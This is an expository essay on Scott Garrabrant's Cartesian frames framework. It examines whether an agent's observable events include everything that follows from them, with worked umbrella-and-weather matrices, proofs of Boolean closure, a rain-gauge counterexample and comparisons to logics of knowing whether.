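# Whether an agent's observations include everything that follows from them

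## Agents, possible worlds and the question about observation

In the formal study of agents, an observation is the information about the world that an agent can use when choosing what to do. Computer scientists, economists and philosophers have built many models of agents that act on observations, and these models differ in how much an observation contains.

An agent decides each morning whether to carry an umbrella, and it has a camera pointed at the street. On a strict view, the agent observes only an array of pixel values and infers everything else it believes. Yet most people would say that a woman looking out of a window observes that it is raining. If it is raining, then the sky is not clear, and the weather is either rain or snow. The agent may observe all of these facts, or it may observe one and infer the others afterwards. A modeller has to decide which, because the agent in a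 model can act only on what the model makes available to it.

### Possible worlds and events

A possible world is one complete way things could turn out, at the model's level of detail. The umbrella story has four possible worlds. The agent has an umbrella in ur and us, but not in nr and ns. It rains in ur and nr, and the sun shines in us and ns. W is the set of all worlds in a model, so here W = {ur, us, nr, ns}. These worlds don't specify the umbrella's colour, so the model can't represent it.

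An event is a set of possible worlds and represents a property that a world may have or lack. *A Model for Knowledge*, a chapter of the textbook *Reasoning About Knowledge* by Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, uses the example of rain in London. This event is the set of all worlds in which it rains in London, and it holds at a world exactly when that world belongs to the set. In the umbrella model, rain is R = {ur, nr} and having an umbrella is U = {ur, us}. "Not" corresponds to the worlds of W outside an event, "and" to the worlds two events share, and "or" to the worlds in at least one of them. The four worlds give 2⁴ = 16 events, including the empty set, which holds nowhere, and W, which holds everywhere.

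Logical consequence becomes a relation between sets. An event T follows from an event S when every world in S is also in T, or in symbols S ⊆ T. A consequence is thus a larger set and a weaker claim. Four events follow from R in the umbrella model:

- R itself, "it rains";
- {ur, nr, us}, "it rains or the agent has an umbrella";
- {ur, nr, ns}, "it rains or the agent has no umbrella";
- W, which cannot fail.

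Whether one statement follows from another depends on which worlds W contains. In the umbrella model, "it rains" follows from "the sun is not shining" only because the modeller left out every world with snow or plain cloud. If W contained even one snowy world, the inclusion would fail. The choice of worlds can also make logical consequences out of facts that nobody would ordinarily call logical. If rain wets the street in every world of W, then "the street is wet" is a logical consequence of "it rains" in that model, although the reason is physical.

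Under this definition, two sentences that are true in exactly the same worlds also pick out the same event, however they are worded. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Possible Worlds* notes an awkward result for David Lewis's theory, which treats a proposition as a set of worlds. Since there is only one set of all worlds, there is only one necessary truth. On this account, a hard theorem of arithmetic follows from the fact that it is raining as trivially as anything else does.

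A partition divides W into non-overlapping events, called cells, that together cover W. The weather divides the four umbrella worlds into the cells {ur, nr} and {us, ns}, and the umbrella divides them into {ur, us} and {nr, ns}. The coarsest partition has W as its only cell, and the finest puts each world in its own cell. Partitions are a natural way to describe a source of information. Two worlds share a cell when the source gives the same reading in both.

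Suppose the worlds in W are detailed enough to record the camera's image, and let P be the event that the camera delivers this particular image. Rain, the event R, follows from P if W has no world in which the same image appears in dry weather. If the modeller includes a dry world in which a neighbour produces the same image by spraying the lens with a garden hose, P is no longer a subset of R, and the image doesn't settle the weather. If P ⊆ R, anything that follows from R also follows from P, so "rain" and "rain or snow" are both sets that contain P. The sets don't mark where perception stops and inference begins, so any such point has to come from the model of the agent.

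### From inputs and outputs to frames

In the usual model of an agent, the modeller stipulates what the agent observes. At each step the agent receives an observation from the environment as input and returns an action as output, which changes the environment. Anything further that the agent comes to know belongs to its internal processing. Scott Garrabrant (2020), in *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, calls this the cybernetic agent model and cites AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, as an instance. He objects that such models take the agent, the environment and a simple, stable exchange between them as given, and that they commit the modeller to one way of dividing the world into variables. The modeller must also decide in advance what counts as output, since a speaking agent's output might be the movements of its mouth or the words it says.

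Garrabrant starts from choice instead. A Cartesian frame over a set W of possible worlds is a triple C = (A, E, ·), where A is the set of options for the agent and E is the set of options for the environment. The function · : A × E → W gives the world a · e that results when the agent takes option a and the environment takes option e. A finite frame can be written as a matrix whose rows are the agent's options, whose columns are the environment's options and whose entries are worlds.

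This is much like a decision theorist's table, with acts down the side and states of the world along the top, except that the entries are worlds instead of payoffs. A bare frame contains no utilities or probabilities. It lists what the agent could do, but not what the agent will do or ought to do.

Here is the frame C₁ for an agent that chooses about the umbrella without any view of the weather:

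| C₁ | r (rain) | s (sun) |
|---|---|---|
| u (umbrella) | ur | us |
| n (no umbrella) | nr | ns |

If the agent takes u and the environment takes r, the result is ur. Whichever row the agent takes, it does the same thing about the umbrella in both kinds of weather.

The frame C₂ describes an agent that can look outside before it decides:

| C₂ | r (rain) | s (sun) |
|---|---|---|
| u (umbrella) | ur | us |
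| n (no umbrella) | nr | ns |
| u↔r (umbrella if and only if rain) | ur | ns |
| u↔s (umbrella if and only if sun) | nr | us |

C₂ has the same worlds and columns as C₁, plus two extra rows. It adds no sensor and no signal from the weather to the agent. The agent has two options in each of two kinds of weather, so there are 2² = 4 ways to match umbrellas to weather, and C₂ contains them all. Garrabrant (2020), in the talk slides *Cartesian Frames*, also builds C₂ from two smaller frames, one with only the rain column and one with only the sun column. The agent picks one row from each. Picking the umbrella in both gives u, and picking it in neither gives n. Picking it only in the rain frame gives u↔r, and picking it only in the sun frame gives u↔s.

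Garrabrant does not treat u and n as more basic than the other two rows. Those rows can be described as policies made out of u and n, but one could equally take "match the rain" and "match the sun" as basic, and then u is the policy of matching the rain if it rains and matching the sun if it is sunny. For a similar reason, he calls a row a possible way for the agent to be rather than an "action". In his framework, observing the rain means being able to make one's choice depend on it, which the agent of C₂ can do and the agent of C₁ cannot.

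### Where the framework comes from

Garrabrant developed Cartesian frames at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that researches AI safety. He published the *Introduction*, the first of twelve posts, on 22 October 2020, gave his talk three days later, and finished the series on 11 November. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021), a paper for philosophers, followed in September 2021 and presents part of the theory. It concentrates on levels of description and on subagents, which are agents that are parts of other agents, as a sales department is part of a corporation. The account of observation comes from the 2020 posts.

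A Cartesian frame is exactly a Chu space, an older structure that mathematicians mostly study through category theory. Garrabrant renamed it to mark his interpretation of it in terms of agency.

Garrabrant wanted to use the object to derive inputs, outputs and time, which other models assume. His closest comparison is with game theory. A game in extensive form is a tree that shows who moves when and what each player knows at that moment. A game in normal form is a table of complete strategies and their results. In the version of the ultimatum game in *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, a proposer offers 6 or 3 out of 12, and a responder accepts or rejects. The responder hears the offer before answering and so has four strategies: accept either offer, accept only the 6, accept only the 3, or reject both. The table has four rows for her strategies and two columns for the offers, the same shape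 as C₂ and for the same reason. Garrabrant asks when one can recover facts about timing and information from an unlabelled table. Judea Pearl's work on causality similarly goes from a joint probability distribution over many variables to a diagram of what causes what.

The modeller derives what the agent observes from the frame's matrix instead of specifying it separately. The question about pixels and rain therefore becomes a question about which rows the matrix contains.

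### Observing whether and observing that

Garrabrant raises this question in section 4.1 of the *Introduction*, just after showing that an agent that can observe two events can also observe any event formed from them with "not", "and" and "or". He contrasts his notion of observation with the standard one, which sharply separates the agent's immediate sensory data from the other things it might know. He writes that observables "include all of the information that logically follows from the agent's observations".

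Applied to the camera, this remark seems to give the broadest answer, that the agent would observe the pixels, the rain if rain follows from the pixels, and everything that follows from the rain. But "observe" takes two constructions in English, and the remark means something different under each.

An agent observes *that* S when its observation in the actual world rules out every world where S fails. It observes *whether* S when it can condition on S however S turns out, so S and its opposite have the same status. People make the same distinction when they talk about knowledge. Fagin and colleagues describe a man walking through San Francisco on a sunny day with no news from London. He knows that it is sunny in San Francisco but not whether it is sunny in London, because the worlds he considers possible include some with sun there and some with rain.

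Observing *whether* and observing *that* also concern different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Common Knowledge* distinguishes what agents can know, which their sources of information determine in advance over the whole space of worlds, from what they in fact know, which depends on which world is actual. Observing *whether* belongs with what agents can know, since it concerns a whole partition and one can ask about it before the weather is settled. Observing *that* concerns only the cell containing the actual world.

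Whether an agent's observations include their consequences can depend on whether we mean observing that something is true or observing whether it is true. Suppose the weather is rain, snow or dry, and the agent has a gauge that distinguishes rain from the other two but cannot distinguish snow from dry weather. "There is precipitation" follows from "it rains". On a rainy day the gauge rules out snow and dry weather, so the agent observes both that it rains and that there is precipitation. On any other day the gauge leaves both snow and dry weather open. The agent can therefore observe whether it rains but not whether there is precipitation, even though precipitation follows from rain.

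Garrabrant defines observing *whether* something is the case, since a conditional policy needs an instruction for each way things might go. "Logically follows" fits better with observing *that* something is the case. Someone who confuses the two will conclude that the agent with the gauge can follow the policy "wear boots if and only if there is precipitation", which the agent cannot carry out on a snowy morning.

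## Observation as the ability to act conditionally

Garrabrant's definition of observing grew out of his earlier essay *Knowledge is Freedom*, which was online by February 2018. In that essay, an agent knows a fact if it can freely choose which of its available policies to follow based on how the fact turns out. Suppose an agent could follow a policy of always pushing a red button or a policy of always pushing a green one. If it knows whether the sky is blue, it could also push red if the sky is blue and green if it isn't. Garrabrant labels the essay a "Type Error" and admits that he is confused about what "could" means in it.

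He changed what a fact is when he carried the idea over to Cartesian frames. In *Knowledge is Freedom*, a fact divides up the environments the agent might face. In a Cartesian frame, an event is a set of worlds, and the agent helps to determine which world comes about. Some events therefore depend partly or wholly on what the agent does, and these are the ones it can't observe.

### The definition

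Take a frame C = (A, E, ·), an event S and two options a0 and a1 of the agent. The set if(S, a0, a1) consists of every option a in A that meets two conditions for every e in E:

- if a · e is in S, then a · e = a0 · e;
- if a · e is not in S, then a · e = a1 · e.

Such an option is a conditional policy on S. It has the same result as a0 wherever it leads to an S-world, and the same result as a1 everywhere else. The set may contain one option, several or none. S is observable if the set is never empty, whichever two options we start from:

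Obs(C) = {S ⊆ W : for all a0, a1 ∈ A there is an a ∈ if(S, a0, a1)}.

The order of a0 and a1 matters, so each pair of different options gives two conditional policies, and the agent needs both. If even one policy is missing, S is unobservable. The conditions refer to the world that the conditional policy produces, a · e, not the world that a0 or a1 would have produced. This distinction matters for events that the agent can influence, but not for the weather, which is the same whatever the agent does.

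Garrabrant's observability, a property of a single event relative to an agent's options, differs from observability in control theory. There, according to IEEE's *Observability*, a system is observable if one can infer its internal state from its inputs and outputs over a finite time. This is a property of the whole system, and it doesn't depend on what anyone could do with the information.

### Checking the umbrella frames

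In C₁, the agent decides whether to take the umbrella without seeing the weather. The rows are u = (ur, us) and n = (nr, ns). To test whether the agent can observe rain, R = {ur, nr}, we look for the policy "u if it rains, n if it doesn't". This policy must give ur in the rain column and ns in the sun column. Neither row is (ur, ns), so if(R, u, n) is empty and the agent can't observe whether it rains.

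The agent also can't observe the event "the agent has an umbrella", U = {ur, us}, because if(U, n, u) is empty. Row u always leads into U, where it would have to agree with n, and row n always leads outside U, where it would have to agree with u. Both rows do belong to if(U, u, n), since row u always leads into U and agrees with u, while row n always leads outside U and agrees with n.

The empty event and W are observable in any frame. No world is in the empty event, so a1 is the conditional policy on it. Every world is in W, so a0 is the conditional policy on W.

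C₂ adds the rows u↔r = (ur, ns) and u↔s = (nr, us). To condition on rain here, we take the rain entry of a0 and the sun entry of a1, and look for a row with those two entries. The table gives that row for each of the sixteen ordered pairs:

| "a0 if rain, a1 if not" | a1 = u | a1 = n | a1 = u↔r | a1 = u↔s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a0 = u | u | u↔r | u↔r | u |
| a0 = n | u↔s | n | n | u↔s |
| a0 = u↔r | u | u↔r | u↔r | u |
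| a0 = u↔s | u↔s | n | n | u↔s |

Every cell contains a row of C₂, so the agent can observe whether it rains. It can also observe whether the sun shines, since swapping a0 and a1 turns a policy on an event into a policy on its opposite.

### Why an agent cannot observe what it controls

One lemma shows that the remaining twelve of the sixteen events in the umbrella model are not observable. If S is observable, then each column of the matrix lies wholly inside S or wholly outside it. In his talk slides, Garrabrant states this condition for any two options a0 and a1: for each e, a0 · e is in S if and only if a1 · e is in S.

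To prove it, suppose S is observable but some column e is mixed. Then one option, a0, leads outside S in that column, and another, a1, leads into S. Since S is observable, there is an option a in if(S, a0, a1). Either a · e is in S or it isn't.

- If a · e is in S, then a · e = a0 · e, which is not in S.
- If a · e is not in S, then a · e = a1 · e, which is in S.

Both cases are contradictory, so an observable event has no mixed columns.

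The policy a would have to make S false whenever S is true, and true whenever S is false. In the umbrella story, this is the instruction "have no umbrella if you have one, and have one if you don't", which resembles the sentence "this sentence is false". Adding a row wouldn't help, because the new row would also have some world in column e, and that world is either in S or not. By contrast, the blind agent of C₁ fails to observe rain only because it lacks a row that a larger matrix could contain.

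Garrabrant describes the same contradiction in *Knowledge is Freedom*, for an agent that tries to know its own action. He considers a policy under which the agent takes action b wherever it takes action a, and takes a everywhere else. No agent can follow that policy in a consistent environment, so an agent that always has at least two actions available can't know which one it takes.

In both umbrella frames, the columns contain {ur, nr} and {us, ns}, so by the lemma an observable event must include both worlds of a column or neither. Only the empty event, rain, sun and W meet this condition. All four are observable in C₂. In C₁, rain is not observable because the frame lacks a required row, so its complement, sun, is not observable either. Only the empty event and W are observable in C₁.

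This also shows that the lemma's condition is necessary but not sufficient. Both columns of C₁ are unmixed with respect to rain, but rain is not observable there. The environment alone must determine whether an observable event happens, and the agent must also have every way of responding to it.

It follows that no event is both observable and controllable if the environment has at least one option. If the agent controls S, then some row lies wholly inside S and another lies wholly outside it. Every column crosses both rows, so every column is mixed, and by the lemma S is not observable. The environment needs at least one option because a matrix without columns has no entries that could violate any condition, so every event would be both observable and controllable for an agent with at least one option.

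*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* also contains a version for events that the agent can ensure but may not be able to prevent. If the agent can both observe and ensure S, then S is inevitable, whatever the agent does. Because the agent can ensure S, one row lies wholly inside S. Each column therefore has at least one entry in S, and by the lemma each column then lies wholly inside S.

Although the definition does not include time, Garrabrant sees a hint of it in these results, since an agent can apparently observe only what is settled before its choice takes effect.

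### Agents with too little or too much choice

The definition gives some surprising results at the extremes. Suppose first that the agent is a powerless bystander with a single option, and that the environment decides both the weather and the umbrella:

| C₄ | e₁ | e₂ | e₃ | e₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the only option | ur | nr | us | ns |

The agent has only one option, so the only pair to test is that option with itself. The policy "do this if S, and do this if not S" is the same as that option. All sixteen events are therefore observable, and none is controllable.

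The same holds for an agent with many options that make no difference. Garrabrant and colleagues treat two rows with identical entries as the same act, and *Controllables and Observables, Revisited* (Garrabrant 2020) shows that deleting duplicate rows and columns leaves the observables unchanged. For example, a prisoner whose only choice is which tune to whistle is a one-option agent in a model whose worlds don't record tunes.

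If we transpose the matrix of C₄, we get C₅, whose agent alone decides which world occurs. C₅ has four rows, one for each world, and a single column. An observable event must contain all of that column or none of it, so the agent observes only the empty event and W. It controls the other fourteen events.

In C₃ there is a third thing that the environment might do. A meteor, m, hits the earth before the agent is born:

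| C₃ | r (rain) | s (sun) | m (meteor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | ur | us | m |
| n | nr | ns | m |
| u↔r | ur | ns | m |
| u↔s | nr | us | m |

The agent can observe whether it rains and whether the sun shines. It can also observe whether the meteor strikes, even though the agent doesn't exist in the world where that happens. To follow "a0 if the meteor strikes, a1 if it doesn't", the agent can take a1, because a0 and a1 have the same result in the meteor column. The agent controls no events, because a controllable event must contain every outcome in one row and none in another, and every row contains m, the outcome where the meteor strikes. It can still ensure that either it has an umbrella or the meteor strikes.

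### Comparison with ordinary observing

Garrabrant anticipates the complaint that he has these cases backwards, since one might call the agent of C₅ all-seeing and the agent of C₄ powerless and blind. He replies in the *Introduction* that his framework is about choices, and that the closest thing to an input in it is the answer to the question "What can I condition my choices on?" Observing is then a fact about which options an agent has, not an action such as turning on the Weather Channel.

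This is a good reply for the all-powerful agent. Someone choosing what colour to paint a wall can't wait to see what colour she paints it before she chooses. She may know the colour before she starts painting, but that knowledge comes from her choice and can't guide it. Even in everyday speech, it would be odd to call that knowledge an input.

The reply is weaker for the bystander. If the whistling prisoner is in a windowless cell, he still observes, by the definition, whether it is raining in London, even though nothing about him depends on whether it is. Observing in the ordinary sense requires some link between the fact and the observer, but the definition requires only that the agent not lack any conditional policy because that link is missing. An agent with nothing to decide meets this requirement automatically.

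Sometimes people would say that someone observes a fact, but he doesn't count as observing it under the definition. Suppose a man has to decide the night before whether to take his umbrella, and then sees from the bus that it is raining. The frame for his choice is C₁, in which rain is not observable. Observing whether S is therefore closer to finding out about S in time to act on it, except that someone who can't act at all also counts as observing whether S.

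A reader of *Knowledge is Freedom* proposed a repair for the one-option case. An agent would have to be able to demonstrate its knowledge by having some policy under which it acts differently depending on whether the fact is true. An agent with only one action has no such policy. The proposal doesn't apply directly to frames, because the entries of a frame are worlds, not actions. A world in S always differs from a world outside S, so every option would pass. A version for frames could instead require the agent's choice to make a difference in at least one column inside S and at least one outside it.

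This would exclude both the bystander and the meteor, but an agent could then observe two events without observing their "or". In C₃ the agent could still observe whether it rains and whether the sun shines, since its choice matters in both the rain column and the sun column. It could no longer observe whether there is rain or sun, because the only column outside that event is the meteor's, where its choice doesn't matter. Under Garrabrant's definition, an agent that observes two events always observes their "or", partly because the definition allows the vacuous cases.

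He also mentions a more general notion, distinguishing an event S from a non-overlapping event T. The conditional policy must agree with a0 in S-worlds and with a1 in T-worlds. In any remaining column it may agree with either. For example, someone looking through a dirty window might tell a downpour from a clear sky but still be unsure about drizzle. Observing whether S is the special case in which T is everything outside S, and Garrabrant keeps to that case for simplicity.

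### Removing columns and adding rows

Removing columns from a frame never destroys an observable. If an option meets the two conditions in every column, it still meets them in the columns that remain. Garrabrant and colleagues call this operation assuming, because the modeller assumes that the environment won't take the options those removed columns represent.

Assumptions of this kind can create observables as well. Suppose the agent's camera sometimes gives a wrong reading, and the agent can respond only to the reading:

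| | rain, right reading | rain, wrong reading | sun, right reading | sun, wrong reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always an umbrella | ur | ur | us | us |
| never an umbrella | nr | nr | ns | ns |
| umbrella if the reading is "rain" | ur | nr | ns | us |
| umbrella if the reading is "sun" | nr | ur | us | ns |

To observe the rain, the agent would need the row (ur, ur, ns, ns), which isn't there. How often the camera fails makes no difference, since a bare frame contains no probabilities. In *Knowledge is Freedom*, Garrabrant counts a proxy that is wrong in a few environments as a form of partial knowledge, since the agent can still correlate its action with the fact. The definition of Obs(C) has no such middle category. If the modeller assumes that the camera is always right, the two columns with wrong readings disappear, leaving C₂, in which the agent can observe the rain.

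A modeller can take this too far. If the modeller removes the sun column from C₁, even the agent that cannot see the weather observes whether it rains, because every world left in the matrix is rainy.

Adding rows is less predictable. It never takes away control, since the rows that ensured or prevented an event are still there. But each new option is a new candidate for a0 and a1, so the agent needs more conditional policies for an event to be observable. Building C₂ one row at a time shows this. With u alone, the agent has one option and all sixteen events are observable. Adding n gives C₁, with two observables. Adding u↔r leaves the observables unchanged, because the agent still lacks "n if it rains, u if it doesn't". Adding u↔s supplies that policy and raises the number of observables to four. Garrabrant calls observables "much less well-behaved" than controllables in *Controllables and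 Observables, Revisited*.

In an example from *Knowledge is Freedom*, an agent gains options by thinking. A number can be 1, 2, 3 or 4, and the agent has two actions, x and y. Before acting, it has time to work out whether the number is odd or whether it is greater than 2, but not both. An agent that only ever learns whether the number is odd has four policies, and it knows whether the number is odd. The agent that can choose what to work out has those four and two more, which depend on size. But it can't follow the policy "if the number is odd, do x for 1 and y for 3; if it is even, do x", since that requires both pieces of information. So it doesn't know whether the number is odd, although it can do everything the more limited agent can.

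An agent can also lose observables by giving up options. Garrabrant and colleagues call the removal of rows "committing", since the agent commits to choosing among the rows that remain. Garrabrant remarks in the essay that an ordinary commitment of the form "if you do X, I will do Y" doesn't make an agent lose knowledge, and he finds it weird that other commitments can. If the agent of C₂ rules out just u↔s, then by the definition it can no longer observe whether it rains, although it can still choose u↔r and take an umbrella exactly when it rains.

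## Which consequences are included and which are not

Garrabrant proves in *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* that Obs(C) is closed under Boolean combinations, so if S and T are observable, then "not S", "S or T" and "S and T" are too. But Obs(C) is not closed under supersets, so an event can follow from an observable event without being observable itself.

### Combining observable events

For "not S", we only need to swap a0 and a1, as with rain and sun in C₂.

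For "S or T", take any two options a0 and a1. Since S is observable, there is an option a2 in if(S, a0, a1). Since T is observable, there is also an option a3 in if(T, a0, a2). In any column e, the world a3 · e falls under one of three cases:

- If a3 · e is in T, then a3 · e = a0 · e.
- If a3 · e is in S but not in T, then a3 · e = a2 · e. So a2 · e is in S, and therefore equals a0 · e.
- If a3 · e is in neither, then a3 · e = a2 · e. So a2 · e is outside S, and therefore equals a1 · e.

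The option a3 acts like a0 wherever S or T holds and like a1 everywhere else, so it belongs to if(S ∪ T, a0, a1). (An early version of Garrabrant's post mistakenly had S in place of T in the second step.) "S and T" needs no separate argument, because it is the same event as "not (not S or not T)".

As an example of the proof, let the weather be rain (r), snow (f, for flakes) or sun (s), and let the agent decide about its umbrella as before. There are now six worlds: ur, uf, us, nr, nf and ns. An agent that can tell all three kinds of weather apart has 2³ = 8 policies. Let S be rain, T be snow, a0 "always an umbrella" and a1 "never an umbrella". Then a2 is "an umbrella if and only if it rains", with the row (ur, nf, ns). The option a3 follows a0 in snow and a2 otherwise. Its row is (ur, uf, ns), so it takes an umbrella in rain or snow.

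The step from a2 to a3 adds a second condition to a policy that is already conditional. The definition allows this because it covers every pair of options, including conditional ones. An agent that could condition only once, like the one in *Knowledge is Freedom* that has time for only one calculation, couldn't take this step.

### Why a consequence can be unobservable

Now give the agent the rain gauge from the earlier example, which can't tell snow from dry weather. It has four of the eight policies:

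| D | r (rain) | f (snow) | s (sun) |
|---|---|---|---|
| always an umbrella | ur | uf | us |
| never an umbrella | nr | nf | ns |
| umbrella if and only if it rains | ur | nf | ns |
| umbrella if and only if it doesn't rain | nr | uf | us |

Each row of D combines a choice for rain with a choice for the rest of the weather, and D contains all four combinations. Rain is observable because the agent can condition on it by taking the rain entry of a0 and the other two entries of a1, which always gives a row of D.

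Precipitation, the event "it rains or snows", follows from rain. To observe it, the agent would need the row (ur, uf, ns), which means carrying an umbrella in rain and snow but not in sun. D has no such row, so precipitation is not observable. Observing precipitation would not be self-contradictory, unlike an agent observing its own umbrella, because each column lies entirely inside or outside the event. A larger matrix could contain the missing policies.

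If we add rows to D until precipitation is observable, the matrix must contain all eight possible rows. For any choices x for rain, y for snow and z for sun, D already has a row with x in rain and y in snow, and a row with z in sun. Since precipitation is observable, there must also be a row that matches the first when there is precipitation and the second when there isn't, which is (x, y, z). With all eight rows, the agent also observes snow and sun, so we can't give it this one consequence of rain without improving its gauge in other ways. Adding only the row (ur, uf, ns) would make rain unobservable, because the agent would still lack the policy "no umbrella if it rains, otherwise as in the new row".

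Garrabrant says in the fifth post of his series, published on 30 October 2020, that observability is not closed under supersets. He mentions this in passing while comparing detailed and coarse descriptions of the same situation.

If the definition were changed to make every consequence of an observable event observable, while keeping the closure under Boolean combinations, every event would be observable. Let S be rain, which is observable, and let T be any event, such as "the agent has an umbrella". By closure, "not S" is also observable. "S or T" follows from S, and "not S or T" follows from "not S", so both would be observable. T is the event "(S or T) and (not S or T)", so it would be observable too.

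By the lemma that an observable event has no mixed columns, this can happen only if each column contains a single world. If a column contained more than one world, the event consisting of just one of them would make that column mixed. Conversely, if each column contains a single world, all options have the same results and every event is observable. So Obs(C) is closed under supersets only when the agent's choice makes no difference to which world results, as with the powerless bystander of C₄.

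### The partition behind the observables

When W is finite, a single partition describes all the observables. For any world w, the intersection of all observable events containing w is itself observable, because there are only finitely many such events. This intersection is the smallest observable event containing w, and we can call it the cell of w.

Two different cells never overlap. Suppose the cell of w contains another world v. Then the cell of w is an observable event that contains v, so the cell of v lies inside it. If the cell of v left out w, we could subtract the cell of v from the cell of w and get a smaller observable event that still contains w, which is impossible. So the cell of v contains w, and by the same reasoning the cell of w lies inside the cell of v, which means the two cells are identical.

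Every union of cells is observable, and every observable event is the union of the cells that contain its worlds. For infinite W, this argument would need closure under infinite unions and intersections, which the closure proof doesn't establish. Garrabrant uses the partition as shorthand for Obs(C), since k cells give 2ᵏ observable events.

| Frame | Cells | Observable events |
|---|---|---|
| C₁, no view of the weather | W | 2 |
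| C₂, a view of rain and sun | rain; sun | 4 |
| C₄, the bystander | each of the four worlds | 16 |
| D, the gauge | rain; snow or sun | 4 |

The six worlds of D give 64 events, and the agent observes only four of them: the empty event, rain, "not rain" and W. Precipitation isn't one of them because it contains only half of the cell "snow or sun".

The agent can also pick a separate option for each cell. Suppose there are three cells and the agent wants to follow a1 in Z₁, a2 in Z₂ and a3 in Z₃. It first forms a policy b that follows a2 in Z₂ and a3 elsewhere, and then a policy that follows a1 in Z₁ and b elsewhere. Each additional cell adds one step. The partition thus functions like an instrument with one reading per cell, although the frame contains no instrument. In D, two ways of behaving in rain and two ways of behaving otherwise give 2 × 2 = 4 rows.

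### Two ways in which consequences do follow

The partition also determines what the agent observes in a particular world. The agent observes *that* T if the cell containing the actual world lies inside T. If T′ follows from T, then T is a subset of T′, so the cell also lies inside T′ and the agent observes *that* T′. Observing *that* is therefore closed under every consequence.

Observing *whether* T requires T to be a union of cells. Equivalently, in every world the agent must observe that T or observe that not T. For the gauge, the two notions come apart as follows:

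| Weather | Cell | Does it rain? | Is there precipitation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| rain | rain | observes that it does | observes that there is |
| snow | snow or sun | observes that it doesn't | open |
| sun | snow or sun | observes that it doesn't | open |

Rain is observable because its column has an answer in every row, but precipitation is not, because its column has an answer only in the rows for rainy weather.

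The worlds in which the agent observes that T form the largest observable event inside T. If T is precipitation, this event is rain. The smallest observable event that contains precipitation is the whole of W, because covering snow requires including the cell "snow or sun". T is observable exactly when the largest observable event inside it is also the smallest one that contains it.

An unobservable consequence can still be of some use to the agent. Suppose the agent must never carry an umbrella without precipitation. The policy "an umbrella if and only if it rains" obeys this rule, although it leaves the agent without an umbrella in snow. In general, if S is observable and T follows from S, then any option in if(S, a0, a1) departs from a1 only in worlds where T holds. But the agent can't follow a0 in every world where T holds and a1 elsewhere, unless T is observable or the two options agree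 in the worlds where T holds and S doesn't. If the agent must instead always have an umbrella in rain or snow, the only row of D that complies is "always an umbrella", so the agent has to carry one in the sun too.

Garrabrant's remark that observables include all the information that logically follows from the agent's observations is true if it means that an agent that observes S in some world also observes, in that world, everything that follows from S. It is false if it means that T is observable whenever S is observable and T follows from S, since the gauge is a counterexample.

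There is also a true reading that still concerns observing *whether*, rather than observing *that*. Suppose the answers to finitely many questions, "whether S₁" up to "whether Sₙ", settle whether T, meaning that any two worlds that agree about all of S₁ to Sₙ also agree about T. If S₁ to Sₙ are observable, then T is too. Each possible list of answers picks out an event formed with "and" and "not", which is observable by the closure proof. There are at most 2ⁿ such lists, and T is the union of the events for the lists on which it is true. The argument holds even if W is infinite.

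On this reading, the answer to a further question follows from the agent's observations only if they settle it whichever way they turn out. The answer "yes, it rains" settles whether there is precipitation, but the answer "no" doesn't. A second instrument that detects sunshine would settle the question by itself, since precipitation in this model is the same event as "no sun".

Garrabrant probably meant "follows from" in this narrower sense. The remark comes right after the proof for Boolean combinations, and it is about observables, which he had just defined in terms of *whether*. This reading also supports the contrast he draws with models that separate sensory data from other knowledge, because the definition treats a cell, a union of cells and a complicated combination of several observations in the same way, and gives none of them a special status as the thing the agent really senses.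 But he doesn't say in the remark that he is using the narrower sense.

### The logic of knowing whether

Logicians have found the same pattern in the study of knowledge. In *Knowing Whether* (2013), Fan, Wang and van Ditmarsch study a formal language that can express "the agent knows whether φ" but has no separate symbol for "the agent knows that φ". The agent knows whether φ if φ has the same truth value in all the worlds the agent considers possible. *Beyond knowing that* (2016), a survey of such logics, points out that knowing whether φ is equivalent to knowing that φ or knowing that not φ.

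The idea is older than this use of it. A statement is non-contingent if it is necessarily true or necessarily false. Replacing necessity with knowledge gives knowing whether the statement is true. In 1966, H. A. Montgomery and F. R. Routley proposed contingency and non-contingency as bases for modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility. Humberstone gave axioms for the general case in *The Logic of Non-contingency* (1995), and Kuhn answered two of Humberstone's questions with simple finite sets of axioms in *Minimal Non-contingency Logic* (1995). Fan, Wang and van Ditmarsch brought together the work on non-contingency and knowing whether in *Contingency and knowing whether* (2015).

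Knowing whether is useful to someone who plans before the facts are known. Fan and colleagues describe a conference organiser who needs to know whether the invited participants will come, and can work with any definite answer. They also mention gossip protocols, in which processors call each other to exchange secrets. If a secret is either true or false, then after a call both parties know whether it is true, and the designer doesn't need to know which. A conditional policy likewise specifies what to do for either answer.

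In standard logics of knowledge, an agent that knows that φ and knows that φ implies ψ also knows that ψ. The corresponding principle for knowing whether is invalid:

Kw(φ → ψ) → (Kw φ → Kw ψ)

In the counterexample by Fan and colleagues, the agent can't tell two worlds apart. The statement p is false in both, and q is true in only one. The agent knows whether p, because it knows that p is false. It also knows whether p implies q, because an implication with a false first part is true. But it doesn't know whether q. If p is "it rains" and q is "there is precipitation", this describes the agent with the gauge on a day without rain.

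Several of the rules that do hold for knowing whether match facts about Obs(C):

| Knowing whether | Observables |
|---|---|
| The agent knows whether φ exactly when it knows whether not φ. | If S is observable, so is "not S". |
| The agent knows whether φ if φ is a theorem. | W is observable. |
| If φ and ψ are provably equivalent, the agent knows whether φ exactly when it knows whether ψ. | Observability belongs to events, however we word them. |
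| If the agent knows whether χ implies φ and whether not χ implies φ, it knows whether φ. | If "not S or T" and "S or T" are observable, so is T. |

The rule in the last row is the one that made every event observable when we tried to add closure under supersets.

Fan and colleagues, however, evaluate "knowing whether" at a single world, while observability concerns all worlds at once. On a rainy day, the agent with the gauge knows whether there is precipitation, but precipitation is not an observable event. For this reason, Obs(C) does not satisfy one of their axioms, under which an agent that knows whether φ also knows whether φ implies ψ or knows whether not-φ implies χ, for any ψ and χ.

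Let φ be rain, ψ "the agent has an umbrella" and χ snow. When it rains, the agent observes that "if it doesn't rain, it snows" is true, because it rains. When it doesn't rain, the agent observes that "if it rains, the agent has an umbrella" is true, because it doesn't rain. So the axiom holds every day, but which half holds depends on the weather. Neither conditional is observable. "If it doesn't rain, it snows" is the same event as precipitation, and the agent's choice determines whether "if it rains, the agent has an umbrella" is true in the rain column.

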